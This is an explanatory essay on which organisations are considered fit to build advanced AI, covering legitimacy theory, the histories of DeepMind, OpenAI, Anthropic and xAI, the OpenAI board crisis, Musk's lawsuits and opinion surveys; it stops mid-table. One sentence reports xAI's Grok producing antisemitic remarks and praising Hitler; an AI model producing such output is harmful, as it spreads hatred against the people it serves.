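# Who is considered fit to build advanced AI, how that judgement changes, and what it means for a pause

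## What does it mean for a developer to be acceptable?

Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the more capable ones their developers are trying to build. In 2026 these are large models that write text and code, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. The best known are OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Only a few organisations can build such systems. People have argued for years about which organisations should, and the answers have changed more than once.

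Several of these companies say they aim to build superintelligence, an AI system that far surpasses the best humans at nearly every mental task. Nobody has built one. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, defines it as a system that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, while the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition against rushing to build one, puts the threshold at "essentially all". A ban that used the first definition would take effect earlier.

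### The candidates

The field is small mostly because building advanced AI takes so much money and so many chips. Training a leading model means running enormous quantities of text and other data through tens of thousands of specialised chips, often for months. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. The estimate misses some chips, so these shares are approximate.

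Owning chips is a different business from building advanced AI, though. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the laboratories inside Google and Meta presumably run mostly on their parent companies' hardware, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly rented theirs. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the top laboratories probably still use less than half of the world's AI computing power. Their share is growing, however, and spending on the build-out is approaching $1 trillion a year. A newcomer needs either money on that scale or the support of a company that has it.

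A builder is an organisation or state that develops advanced AI, as distinct from one that only uses or regulates it. The candidates that come up in argument are these:

- Start-up laboratories. OpenAI and Anthropic exist to build advanced AI, and they depend on investors and rented chips. (A laboratory, or lab, is a company or a unit of one that trains advanced models.)
- Large technology companies. Google and Meta own the hardware and have other businesses to pay for it.
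- Universities and non-profits. They did much of the early research and now lack the computing power to compete.
- National governments and their armed forces. A state could set up its own laboratory, hire contractors, or nationalise, which means taking ownership or control of AI developers in whole or in part.
- Foreign states, and the companies close to them. Which states are foreign depends on who is answering. For most Americans in this debate the word means China.
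- An international body. Many proposals borrow the model of CERN, the particle-physics laboratory that a group of mostly European states funds jointly.
- Anyone at all. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so that anyone with the hardware can run or modify the model.
- Nobody.

Mixtures are possible too. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) of RAND, an American research organisation, gave 2,000 American adults a similar list of options in spring 2025: the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership and no oversight at all. The list did not include universities or "nobody".

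### Acceptability and its neighbours

A developer is acceptable to the degree that those who could stop it or help it are willing to let it proceed. This is close to what sociologists call legitimacy, the belief that an organisation's actions are proper by the norms of its society. *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), a review of the research, quotes David Knoke's 1985 definition of legitimacy as "acceptance by the general public and by relevant elite organizations" of a group's right to exist and to run its affairs as it chooses. Knoke was writing about political associations, but his definition also suits an AI laboratory well because it includes both the public and elites.

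Whether a developer is accepted is a separate question from whether it deserves to be. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) treats legitimacy as depending on an audience's judgement, and distinguishes it from alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues the aims its makers intended. A system may be useful and do exactly what its makers wanted, while the people who live with it still deny that those makers had any right to set its aims. The article gives the example of social media companies, which faced a political backlash even though their platforms had improved for users.

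Trust, popularity and legal permission all bear on whether a developer is acceptable, and people often use them as stand-ins for acceptability, but none of them is the same thing. A voter may distrust a laboratory and still let it carry on because she fears a foreign competitor more, while another may trust its staff completely and want them to stop because he thinks nobody can control what they are making. Popularity is closer to what Deephouse and colleagues call reputation, which is a matter of favour and liking, and many people who like a chatbot have no view on whether its maker should build something far stronger. A company can also comply with every law and still lose its engineers and customers.

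There are also different kinds of acceptance. Deephouse and colleagues list four states an organisation can be in: accepted, when nobody is examining it; proper, when someone has examined it and approved; debated; and illegitimate, when people broadly think it should reform radically or cease to exist. In their example, a food company is accepted by shoppers who take it for granted, proper to inspectors who check it and pass it, and debated after an outbreak of listeria. They consider an unexamined company's standing more secure than an inspected one's, because an inspector may find something next time. They expect few organisations to stay debated for long. *Theorizing the Grey Area between Legitimacy and Illegitimacy* (2022) instead uses a continuum from legitimate to illegitimate, which seems to fit AI laboratories better because they have enthusiastic customers and determined opponents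 at the same time.

### Three grounds for accepting a builder

*Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) distinguishes three grounds on which people accept an organisation: self-interest, moral approval and being taken for granted. Suchman called these pragmatic, moral and cognitive legitimacy.

Self-interest is the most obvious reason to accept a developer. A software firm whose programmers rely on OpenAI's models has a reason to want OpenAI left alone, and so does a town that collects tax from a data centre. People may also back a company that does nothing for them yet, if they expect it to look after their interests later. This kind of support weakens if the benefit, or the expectation of it, does.

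Moral approval rests on a judgement that the organisation is doing right. Anthropic trains Claude with a method it calls Constitutional AI, in which the model criticises and revises its own answers using a list of principles written by the company, without people labelling which outputs are harmful. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) describes the method as a "clear bid to gain our trust and establish legitimacy". The article objects that the word "constitution" carries the standing of an institution people already accept, so part of the approval comes from the familiar name. That may well be true, but it is an objection to the label more than to the technique. Finding out whether written principles make a model behave better requires testing.

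A developer that is taken for granted is accepted without being judged. When Google began to place AI-written answers above its search results, most people who read them were used to searching with Google and had never asked themselves whether it ought to be developing advanced AI. Deephouse and colleagues recall the 1960s saying that no one ever lost their job by buying IBM; managers had to explain their choice only if they bought from another company. This kind of acceptance is the most secure while it lasts, because nobody is questioning the organisation. It ends when some event makes people look, and they then judge the organisation deliberately.

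Suchman's scheme has no separate category for the law, so Deephouse and colleagues add conformity with regulation as a fourth criterion. They also warn against treating the types as fully separate. A government safety test, for instance, can reassure a customer, satisfy a moral critic and make the whole industry look ordinary.

### Least bad, or good enough?

Two questions about builders sound alike and often get the same headline. The ranking question is which of several builders is the least bad, and the threshold question is whether any of them is good enough to be allowed to proceed. Suppose a pollster asks 100 people who they would most like to see build superintelligence, and then whether they would let that first choice go ahead today. All 100 could name a builder and still answer no to the second question.

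| First choice | People choosing it | Would let it proceed | Would let none proceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory A | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| The government | 30 | 8 | 22 |
| Laboratory B | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| Total | 100 | 20 | 80 |

Anyone who would stop their first-choice developer from building advanced AI would presumably also stop the others, which they rate lower. One newspaper could correctly report that Laboratory A is the most trusted builder while another correctly reported that four in five people want nobody to build.

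Suppose one respondent marks each builder out of ten and would let a builder proceed only at six or above. She gives Laboratory A four, the government three and Laboratory B two. She ranks the builders by comparing their marks, but whether she would let one proceed depends only on its own mark. If Laboratory B conceals an accident and drops to one, Laboratory A's lead over it grows, but Laboratory A is no nearer to six. If she becomes less worried about the technology in general and adds three marks to each builder, the order stays the same, but she would now let Laboratory A and the government proceed.

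Whether it matters more that a developer is good enough or that it is better than its rivals depends on whether everyone can be stopped. Some argue that a careful developer should not stop, because a worse one would then build advanced AI first. Anyone who accepts this has concluded that having nobody build it is not a real option, so they can only rank the developers. Someone who thinks a general halt could work has no reason to settle for the least bad developer.

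Surveys can fail to distinguish people who have no opinion from people who want nobody to build advanced AI. In the RAND survey the most common single answer was "none of the above", which Sargent and colleagues read as a way of giving no opinion. This reading has some support, since respondents who cared more about American leadership in AI were more likely to pick one of the named institutions. We would expect that if the people choosing "none" had little interest in the subject. But the same pattern would appear if some of them cared less about American leadership because they wanted nobody to build such systems, and had no other way to express that in the survey.

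### Building, operating, regulating

Building a system means training it. Operating it means running it and deciding who may use it, and regulating it means setting and enforcing rules for both. A person can want a company to build a system, a hospital to operate it and a government agency to regulate it, which is roughly how medicines are handled.

Sargent and colleagues asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable systems, but reported the answers as views on who should *oversee* them. They explain that the public finds it easier to think about who should run a system than about how governance should be structured. That is reasonable, but it makes the answers hard to interpret. Someone who wants private firms to build under strict federal inspection has to choose between "private firms" and "the U.S. Government". The multinational option is even harder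 to interpret, because people who chose it could have had either of two kinds of body in mind. An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would keep a register of approved operators and inspect the places where others train their models, while a "CERN for AI" could run the most advanced systems itself.

### Who can stop a builder, or help it

In this debate, elites are people whose position gives them direct influence on AI development: officials, legislators, executives, investors and leading researchers. The public is everyone else, acting as voters, customers and neighbours, though one person can act in both roles.

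| Who | What they can give or withhold |
|---|---|
| Voters and local residents | Votes; consent or opposition to a data centre |
| Customers | Subscriptions, and the data and income that come with them |
| Officials and legislators | Laws, licences, permits, export controls, government contracts |
| Investors | Capital |
| Executives of chip and cloud companies | Chips, or time on them |
| Leading researchers | Their labour, and their word on whether a laboratory is safe |

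Journalists and campaigners hold few of these levers and work by moving the people who do.

OpenAI and Anthropic still spend more cash than they take in, so they must win more users, sell to businesses and government agencies, and obtain permits for new data centres, according to an essay in IPS Journal, a magazine of international politics. Of the groups that judge a developer, only the state can close it by force, and public opposition usually affects a developer through officials. That opposition can arrive suddenly. The essay's example is Germany, whose government decided to close the country's nuclear power plants after the Fukushima accident of 2011, under pressure from widespread opposition.

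The public's view of a developer cannot be inferred from that of elites, or the reverse. The research programme behind *Legitimation and Delegitimation in Global Governance* (edited by Bexell, Jönsson and Uhlin, 2022) surveyed citizens and elites in parallel about international organisations and found a consistent gap between their assessments. The researchers traced it to differences in social position, political values, identity and trust in institutions. The surveys did not cover AI laboratories, but such differences remain when the subject is technology.

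### Pause and restriction

A pause is a temporary halt to training or releasing AI systems above some level of capability. A company can pause on its own, and a government or a treaty could impose a pause on many companies. A restriction is a rule that limits who may build advanced AI or on what conditions, such as a licence, an export control that keeps chips from a rival country, or a ban.

Licensing and a pause can rest on different judgements about builders. A licensing scheme makes little sense unless at least one applicant could meet its conditions, but people may support a pause either because they think no builder is fit or because they think a fit builder needs more time. Some proposals combine the two. The Future of Life Institute has polled Americans on the view that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, which amounts to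 a ban with a condition for lifting it but no end date.

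## How did private laboratories come to be the accepted builders?

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London in 2010, when few computer scientists would say in public that they hoped to build a machine as capable as a person, now usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Legg had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence and thought it could be dangerous, and the founders believed that people who worried about the technology should be the ones developing it. The founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI later gave much the same reason, and each group also criticized an existing laboratory.

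Google bought DeepMind in 2014. DeepMind's founders required Google to create an ethics and safety board and to keep DeepMind's technology out of military use. These conditions proved hard to enforce, and the founders had sold the shares that would have given them a vote on such matters. Google never published the names of the board's members. DeepMind's leaders spent years asking for a legal structure that would give them more independence, and in 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had turned them down. In 2025 Google removed the pledge not to develop weapons from its published AI principles.

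### OpenAI as the alternative to Google

DeepMind's success was probably one of the main reasons for OpenAI's founding, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016*. The founders' correspondence, much of which became public through a later lawsuit, supports this. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* opens with an email of 25 May 2015 from Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, to Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Altman wrote that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and had concluded "almost definitely not". If so, he added, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Altman had set aside the question of whether anybody should build AI and begun comparing possible builders, and his email gives no argument for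 doing so.

To make the new builder trustworthy, Altman proposed in June 2015 that a foundation own the technology and use it for the good of the world. If it was unclear what that meant, five people would decide: Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar, Dustin Moskovitz and Altman. Researchers would have a financial stake unconnected with what they built, to reduce the temptation to rush. By November the plan was a non-profit whose board would have to approve the release of anything that might endanger humanity. Musk thought this structure was not ideal and suggested an ordinary company with a non-profit beside it. OpenAI later adopted roughly that structure, and Musk sued over it.

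OpenAI announced itself in December 2015 as a non-profit with no obligation to make money for anyone. Musk insisted on advertising $1 billion in commitments because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He promised to cover whatever other donors did not. He contributed about $38 million, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

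Researchers' approval mattered most to OpenAI, and for a while its mission persuaded them to accept lower pay. The first offer letters set a salary of $175,000, while Facebook had verbally offered one member of the founding team about $1.25 million a year. When DeepMind prepared counteroffers, Altman reported that his recruits were not worried because DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. He still raised their pay by $100,000 each. Two months later Greg Brockman, another co-founder, told Musk that one candidate was balking at the pay cut, and Musk answered that OpenAI should offer more. Moral approval of the kind Suchman describes got the laboratory started, but within a few months it also had to offer researchers considerably more money.

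The founders also advertised openness, but they knew early on that it might not last. In January 2016 a correspondent warned Musk that publishing everything could make the world more dangerous, because it might help an unscrupulous group with a lot of hardware. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that it would make sense to be less open as AI came closer, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing was the right strategy for now, if only for recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". This was not a secret, since Brockman drafted a similar caveat for a magazine's fact-checker that March and OpenAI put one in its Charter two years later. Still, anyone who backed OpenAI because of its name was relying on a policy that its leaders regarded as temporary.

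### The price of chips, and the Charter

The cost of computing made the non-profit form unworkable. In June 2017, Sutskever explained to Musk that a big cluster of chips had once only let Google run many experiments at the same time. This was no great advantage, so a university laboratory could keep up. Now researchers could join hundreds of chips together for one experiment a hundred times larger. A month later, he estimated that Google's main AI group had around 100,000 graphics chips. OpenAI had 600, and he wanted 5,000 as soon as possible. He guessed that AGI would need less than $10 billion of hardware, a sum that no charity was likely to raise.

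Musk, Brockman and Sutskever agreed that summer that a non-profit might no longer be the right form. After Musk circulated an article about China's plans for AI, Brockman sketched three stages: a non-profit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company from 2018, and then a "Government project (when: ??)".

OpenAI's founders could not agree on who would be in charge. Brockman and Sutskever shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might use DeepMind to create what they called an AGI dictatorship. They told Musk it was therefore a bad idea to build a structure in which he could become a dictator himself. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman)* includes that letter and one telling Altman that they had not been able to fully trust him either. OpenAI says that Musk then proposed merging the laboratory into Tesla, put OpenAI's chance of success at zero, and left in February 2018, telling staff that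 he supported them in finding their own way to raise billions. OpenAI published this account while Musk was suing it, so it is one side's version of events.

OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It also makes the unusual promise that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, which left it to judge whether a rival was aligned, careful and close enough to AGI. OpenAI has never invoked the clause.

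The following year OpenAI created a company under the non-profit's control and capped what its investors could earn. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and the rest would go to the non-profit. The cap would limit returns only if the company became enormously valuable, which was the case that worried the founders. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and more than $13 billion in all. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which Altman wrote in 2023, cites the Charter clause and the cap as proof that the company's incentives were sound.

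OpenAI no longer caps investors' returns, and *Our structure* describes ordinary equity, in which every shareholder gains in proportion as the company's value rises. It is less clear whether OpenAI still stands by the Charter clause that promises to stop competing with a safer rival. Euronews (2026) reported that the company would no longer step aside, after Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, set out five principles for OpenAI without repeating the promise. But the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, with the clause in it. *Our principles* does foresee periods of collaboration with "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, but this is a much looser undertaking, with no trigger and no promise to stop competing. OpenAI seems to have stopped relying on the clause without withdrawing it.

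The loss of the profit cap was a more serious change than the rewording of OpenAI's mission statement, because removing the cap altered how much investors could earn. Journalists have overemphasised the rewording. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, stressed that OpenAI had removed the word "safely". Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared the successive wordings and found that in 2024 the company cut nearly everything except one sentence, about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. That sentence is almost word for word the mission in the 2018 Charter.

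### Anthropic and the published safety policy

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's head of research, left at the end of 2020 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues after disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders about safety and the company's direction. In 2021 they founded Anthropic as an alternative to OpenAI, much as OpenAI's founders had set up OpenAI as an alternative to Google.

Anthropic's founders made it a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. In Delaware, where it is registered, only its shareholders can sue over neglect of that purpose. Anthropic added a trust whose members hold no shares and may choose a growing number of its directors, eventually a majority. In 2023 it published a policy under which it would not train or release models above certain levels of capability until specified safeguards were in place, a commitment it loosened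 in 2026. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable documents within a year of Anthropic's policy.

Anthropic's independence from the large technology companies lasted less well, since Google and Amazon became two of its biggest investors. Anthropic also stopped holding back its best work. By its own account, it had a version of Claude in 2022 and chose to study it rather than release it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic put Claude on the market the following March.

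Through the 2010s governments treated a company that said it was building AGI much like any other ambitious start-up, probably because few officials believed it. ChatGPT led them to take these companies more seriously. In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary safety commitments by seven companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The American government was now treating the private laboratories as its negotiating partners on how to build advanced AI, and their published policies gave it something to negotiate over.

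### The board crisis and the restructuring

OpenAI's legal structure faced a major test on 17 November 2023, when the non-profit's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The directors had the legal right to do this, and the structure existed to give them that power. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed a letter threatening to leave. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake* reports that Bret Taylor, a software executive, took over as chair.

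The board could legally close the company, but it could not keep the chief executive out for even a week after dismissing him. The directors had the votes, but the staff had the skills and Microsoft had the chips. Many of the staff also owned shares that they were about to sell. These limits on the board's power applied whether or not safety prompted the dismissal. A law firm commissioned by the new board concluded that concerns about product safety had not prompted it, though a firm in that position is not a disinterested judge.

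Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, as did Jan Leike, who had led its long-term safety work with him and who warned that the company was putting growth ahead of safety. Sutskever then founded Safe Superintelligence, which promised to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Like earlier labs, it was justified as a way to avoid what an existing lab was doing wrong, in this case OpenAI's selling of products.

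In 2024 OpenAI planned to eliminate its non-profit and become a conventional company, but the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, objected, according to *OpenAI completed restructuring, freeing it to go public*. OpenAI announced a compromise in May 2025 and completed it on 28 October 2025. The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation and kept control of the business, which is now a public benefit corporation like Anthropic. The Foundation holds 26%, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors 47%, according to ICT Business' *OpenAI Completes Split into Two Entities*. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, valued the Foundation's share at about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion. Delaware's attorney general issued a "statement of no objection" after OpenAI promised that the company's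 charter would require safety decisions to follow the mission.

The legal ground therefore held in part, because two state officials could refuse their consent. Enforcement had collapsed in less than a week when it depended on directors standing up to their own staff and their main investor. On most matters, the Foundation's control since 2025 depends on directors in the same way, and no dispute has yet tested it.

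### xAI and *Musk v. OpenAI*

By February 2023 Musk was publicly attacking OpenAI as closed and profit-seeking. Altman sent him a hurt text message arguing that OpenAI had ensured that "neither google nor anyone else" was on course for sole control of AGI (Internal Tech Emails, 2026). In March Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the strongest systems. He incorporated his own laboratory, xAI, the same month.

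xAI had a safety theory, though a thin one: an AI that cared above all about understanding the universe would want to keep humanity around, since people are more interesting than their absence. Musk offered no test of this. What won xAI its investors and engineers was his record at Tesla and SpaceX. In 2025 its chatbot, Grok, produced antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler, which xAI put down to a programming error, as cash.ch's *Elon Musk lässt Wettbewerbsklage gegen Apple fallen* recalls. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, in a deal that Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Drops Apple From AI Antitrust Suit, Keeps Aiming At OpenAI* puts at about $1.25 trillion for the combined group. Ten years earlier Musk had written that he helped create OpenAI so that no "one company or person" would control AI.

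Musk first sued OpenAI in early 2024, dropped the case that June and brought a new one in federal court in August. He accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of taking his donations for a charity and turning it into a business for their own benefit, with Microsoft's help. According to the Miami Herald's *Court rules for OpenAI in Musk lawsuit against the company*, OpenAI answered that Musk had not objected to the for-profit arm until he had a competitor of his own. The emails help OpenAI, since they show Musk suggesting an ordinary company in 2015 and doubting the non-profit form in 2017.

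The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury of nine took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding. The verdict form required the jurors to decide this question first and to stop if the suit was late. They therefore never considered whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose, as noted in Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language legal commentary based on the court filings. The judgement did not endorse OpenAI's conversion. Musk wrote afterwards, "The only question is WHEN they did it!", according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*. OpenAI's lawyer called the suit an attempt to sabotage a competitor.

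Musk promised to appeal. He asked the judge for a separate final judgement so that he could appeal immediately, but by August she had not granted one and he had not filed a notice of appeal. The rest of the case continues. Musk and xAI claim that OpenAI and Microsoft restrained competition, for instance by discouraging OpenAI's investors from funding rivals. The judge has expressed doubts about this claim, given the "fierce competition" in the industry, and in July she appointed a mediator. OpenAI has also brought claims against Musk.

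In a separate case in Texas, Musk's companies accuse OpenAI of shutting Grok out of Apple's phones. Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) reports that Apple settled in September 2026 and that a judge has set OpenAI's trial for 15 March 2027. The dispute began over whether OpenAI was fit to build AI, but the question left for the courts is about market share.

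### The case for building it carefully, and the charge of racing

Many newcomers find it odd that people who think AI could be catastrophic found companies to build it. These founders reason that somebody will develop AGI whatever any one person does, and that how it turns out will depend partly on who is at the front. They also think outsiders can do little, because researchers who understand the danger need the strongest systems to study, and governments listen to those who build them. OpenAI's Charter says that policy and safety advocacy alone "would be insufficient", and in *Planning for AGI and beyond* Altman added that the company's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. An individual researcher can similarly reason that if she turns down a job at a laboratory, it will hire somebody who worries less.

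Critics answer that these laboratories created much of the race they said they wanted to temper. The emails are good evidence for this. In February 2016 Musk wanted OpenAI to have "a high sense of urgency" because DeepMind might get there first. In July 2017 Sutskever listed what OpenAI needed in order to be in the business of building safe AGI: the best results in the field every year, more than eight times as many chips, nearly four times as many staff by 2020, and an overwhelming advantage in hardware. Safety research is not on the list. The memo was about money, so the omission may mean little, but a rival who read it would have sped up. OpenAI was set up so that Google would not be first, but its release of ChatGPT gave Google a reason to speed up. Google's managers declared an emergency, and in April 2023 the company merged DeepMind with its other main AI group to move faster.

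Defenders of the newcomers reply that the race was coming anyway. Google had over 150 times as many chips as OpenAI in 2017, and Sutskever expected chips for this kind of work to become ten times faster each year. They argue that the newcomers changed who was in the race more than how fast it went, and that several competing laboratories are safer than one with no check on it. They also point to the newcomers' contributions. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind jointly published a way to train a system on people's judgements of its behaviour, and developers still use descendants of that method to make chatbots follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Critics respond that the same method also made chatbots good enough to sell.

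If Google would have got there at about the same time regardless, one extra laboratory made little difference to the speed, and defenders have to explain why it would have made a large difference to the safety. They have to show that careful builders influence their rivals' standards more than their rivals' pace. That could be true. Anthropic's rivals followed it in publishing a safety policy, and a document is easy to copy. But rivals can also loosen such policies easily, whereas the chips and data centres they have built remain.

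The premise that nobody could have stopped AI was also weaker in 2015 than it looks in hindsight. Altman told Musk that he thought he could recruit many of the top 50 or so AI researchers. If the field depended on so few people, a refusal by most of them might have delayed the work by years. The delay would not have lasted forever, because others would have learned to do the work, and Google had the money to train them. In his email, Altman considered whether AI could be stopped altogether, but not whether it could be delayed.

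## Whom do the public and AI researchers trust to build advanced AI?

The founders of the laboratories had to persuade researchers, investors and officials, but not the public, and before 2018 pollsters seldom asked the public which organisations it would trust with AI. *Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) gave an early and detailed answer for the United States. Zhang and Dafoe worked at the Center for the Governance of AI, a research group at Oxford University. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 2,000 American adults for them between 6 and 14 June 2018.

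### The public in 2018

Each respondent rated their confidence in five organisations, drawn at random from a list of fifteen, "to develop AI in the best interests of the public". The answers were a great deal, a fair amount, not too much, none and "I don't know". Zhang and Dafoe asked separately about confidence to "manage the development and use of AI", using a list that only partly overlapped with the first list. In the table, "confident" means a great deal or a fair amount of confidence.

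| Organisation | Confident it would develop AI well (%) | No confidence (%) | Don't know (%) | Confident it would manage AI well (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University researchers | 50 | 13 | 15 | not asked |
| US military | 49 | 14 | 12 | not asked |
| Tech companies | 44 | 15 | 12 | 42 |
| Microsoft | 44 | 18 | 11 | 38 |
| International research body (e.g. CERN) | 41 | 17 | 19 | 37 |
| Amazon | 40 | 22 | 12 | 35 |
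| Non-profit (e.g. OpenAI) | 40 | 14 | 23 | not asked |
| Google | 39 | 22 | 13 | 33 |
| National Security Agency | 38 | 23 | 13 | not asked |
| Apple | 37 | 22 | 14 | 33 |
| FBI | 35 | 27 | 12 | not asked |
| CIA | 35 | 26 | 13 | not asked |
| NATO | 30 | 23 | 21 | not asked |
| US civilian government | 30 | 24 | 14 | not asked |
| Facebook | 19 | 41 | 13 | 21 |

Between 597 and 730 people judged each organisation's fitness to develop AI, so each figure has a margin of error of about four points. The top and bottom of the table are clear, but the order in the middle means little. University researchers came first, though the price of chips has since kept them from competing.

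People trusted "tech companies" in general more than most of the individual companies they were asked about. The five named companies averaged 36%, nearly nine points lower, and Facebook accounts for half of that gap. Only Microsoft matched the figure for tech companies in general.

Few respondents could have been picturing anything like the systems of 2026. Zhang and Dafoe defined AI as computer systems that do things that usually require human intelligence, such as translating languages and diagnosing disease. When asked which products use AI, most respondents picked virtual assistants and driverless cars, but most thought that Google Search and Google Translate did not use it.

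The answers seem to reflect what people already thought of each institution. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, reported in 2019 that 83% of adults had at least a fair amount of confidence in the military to act in the public interest. In a 2016 Pew survey, 73% had little or no confidence in elected officials. Three months before the interviews, newspapers had revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had harvested the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. The scandal was about privacy, but it probably made people trust Facebook less to develop AI too.

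OpenAI got 40%, though many of the people who rated it knew it only from a description that appeared when they pointed the cursor at the item. The description called OpenAI a non-profit with backing from tech investors "that seeks to develop safe AI", which was more or less how OpenAI described itself. Even with this description available, nearly a quarter of respondents answered "I don't know", the highest share for any organisation. Nine months later, OpenAI announced its capped-profit company.

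On the question about managing AI, the Partnership on AI, an association of companies, academics and civic groups, got 39%, and scientific associations got 38%. The United Nations got 29%. The federal government and the state governments got 27% each, well below the tech companies' 42%. Americans in 2018 rated an organisation roughly the same for building AI as for managing it, and they rated companies above the government for both. They were therefore not assigning the building to companies and the supervision to government, as they do with medicines.

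The Ethics and Governance of AI Fund and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, paid for the survey. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook, but if his funding influenced the results, it did not help the company. Zhang and Dafoe registered their analysis plan in advance, which made it harder to pick convenient results afterwards.

### The researchers in 2019

Machine-learning researchers gave very different answers. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, invited 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two largest general conferences in the field, to take a survey. Between 16 September and 13 October 2019, 524 of them (17%) answered at least part of it. Respondents had to suppose that an organisation could "strongly shape the development and use of advanced AI", and then rate how much they trusted it to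 do so in the public's interest, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal).

Researchers gave their highest trust scores, above 2, to scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations such as CERN. The European Union scored 1.98, the Partnership on AI 1.89 and the United Nations 1.74. Among companies, researchers trusted OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft most. Facebook scored lowest of the American firms, as it had with the public, and the Chinese companies Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba scored below every American firm except Facebook. Zhang and colleagues note that the bodies researchers trusted most played only a small part in developing AI.

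The two groups differ most over the military. On the same scale, the American public gave its military 1.56, while researchers working in the United States gave it 0.73, which is below "not too much trust". The public gave the United Nations only 1.06. Part of the difference over the United Nations may come from the wording. The researchers had to assume that the organisation could shape AI, so they were judging only its intentions, while the public could also have marked it down for lacking the competence to manage AI. That doesn't explain the difference over the military, which few people think lacks resources.

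Researchers can act on such opinions because laboratories need their labour. If their own organisation decided to work on weapons that select and attack targets without human control, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. Some might not follow through, but employees have protested against military work before. In 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a contract to analyse images for the Defense Department, and Google did not renew the contract. Of the researchers surveyed, 59% supported Google's decision and 9% opposed it.

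The survey sampled people who publish at academic conferences, a group that includes few engineers who build products. Those who replied were more likely to work at universities than those who did not. The survey's funders included the Open Philanthropy Project and the Minerva Research Initiative, through which the Defense Department funds social science. The results were unflattering to the department, so there is little reason to suspect that it slanted the questions.

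Nobody seems to have asked similar researchers the 2019 question since. In 2024 Pew asked American adults and a group of AI experts how confident they were that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and majorities of both groups had little or no confidence. Pew chose its experts differently and asked about companies in general, so this does not prove that researchers trust the laboratories they rated well in 2019 any less.

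### The RAND survey and the people who chose "none"

Respondents in 2018 could approve of as many organisations as they liked. Respondents to the RAND survey of March and April 2025 had to name the one they would trust most to run advanced systems or answer "none of the above", which was the most common answer. Sargent and colleagues found that more than half of those who did name one chose a partnership, either between government and business or among several countries. Private firms and the American government drew moderate support.

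To find out who chose what, Sargent and colleagues fitted a multinomial logit, a model that compares the chance of choosing each option with the chance of choosing "none":

ln(chance of an option ÷ chance of "none") = constant + b₁ × monitoring + b₂ × American leadership + b₃ × concern about China + terms for age, income and sex

The first three variables are the respondent's ratings, from 0 to 10, of how important it is to monitor advanced AI, how important it is that the United States leads in AI, and how worrying it would be if China did. Each extra point on a scale multiplies the odds of choosing an option over "none" by e to the power of b.

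| One more point on | Multinational partnership | Public-private partnership | Private firms | US government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of monitoring | 1.23 | 1.02* | 0.91 | 1.12 |
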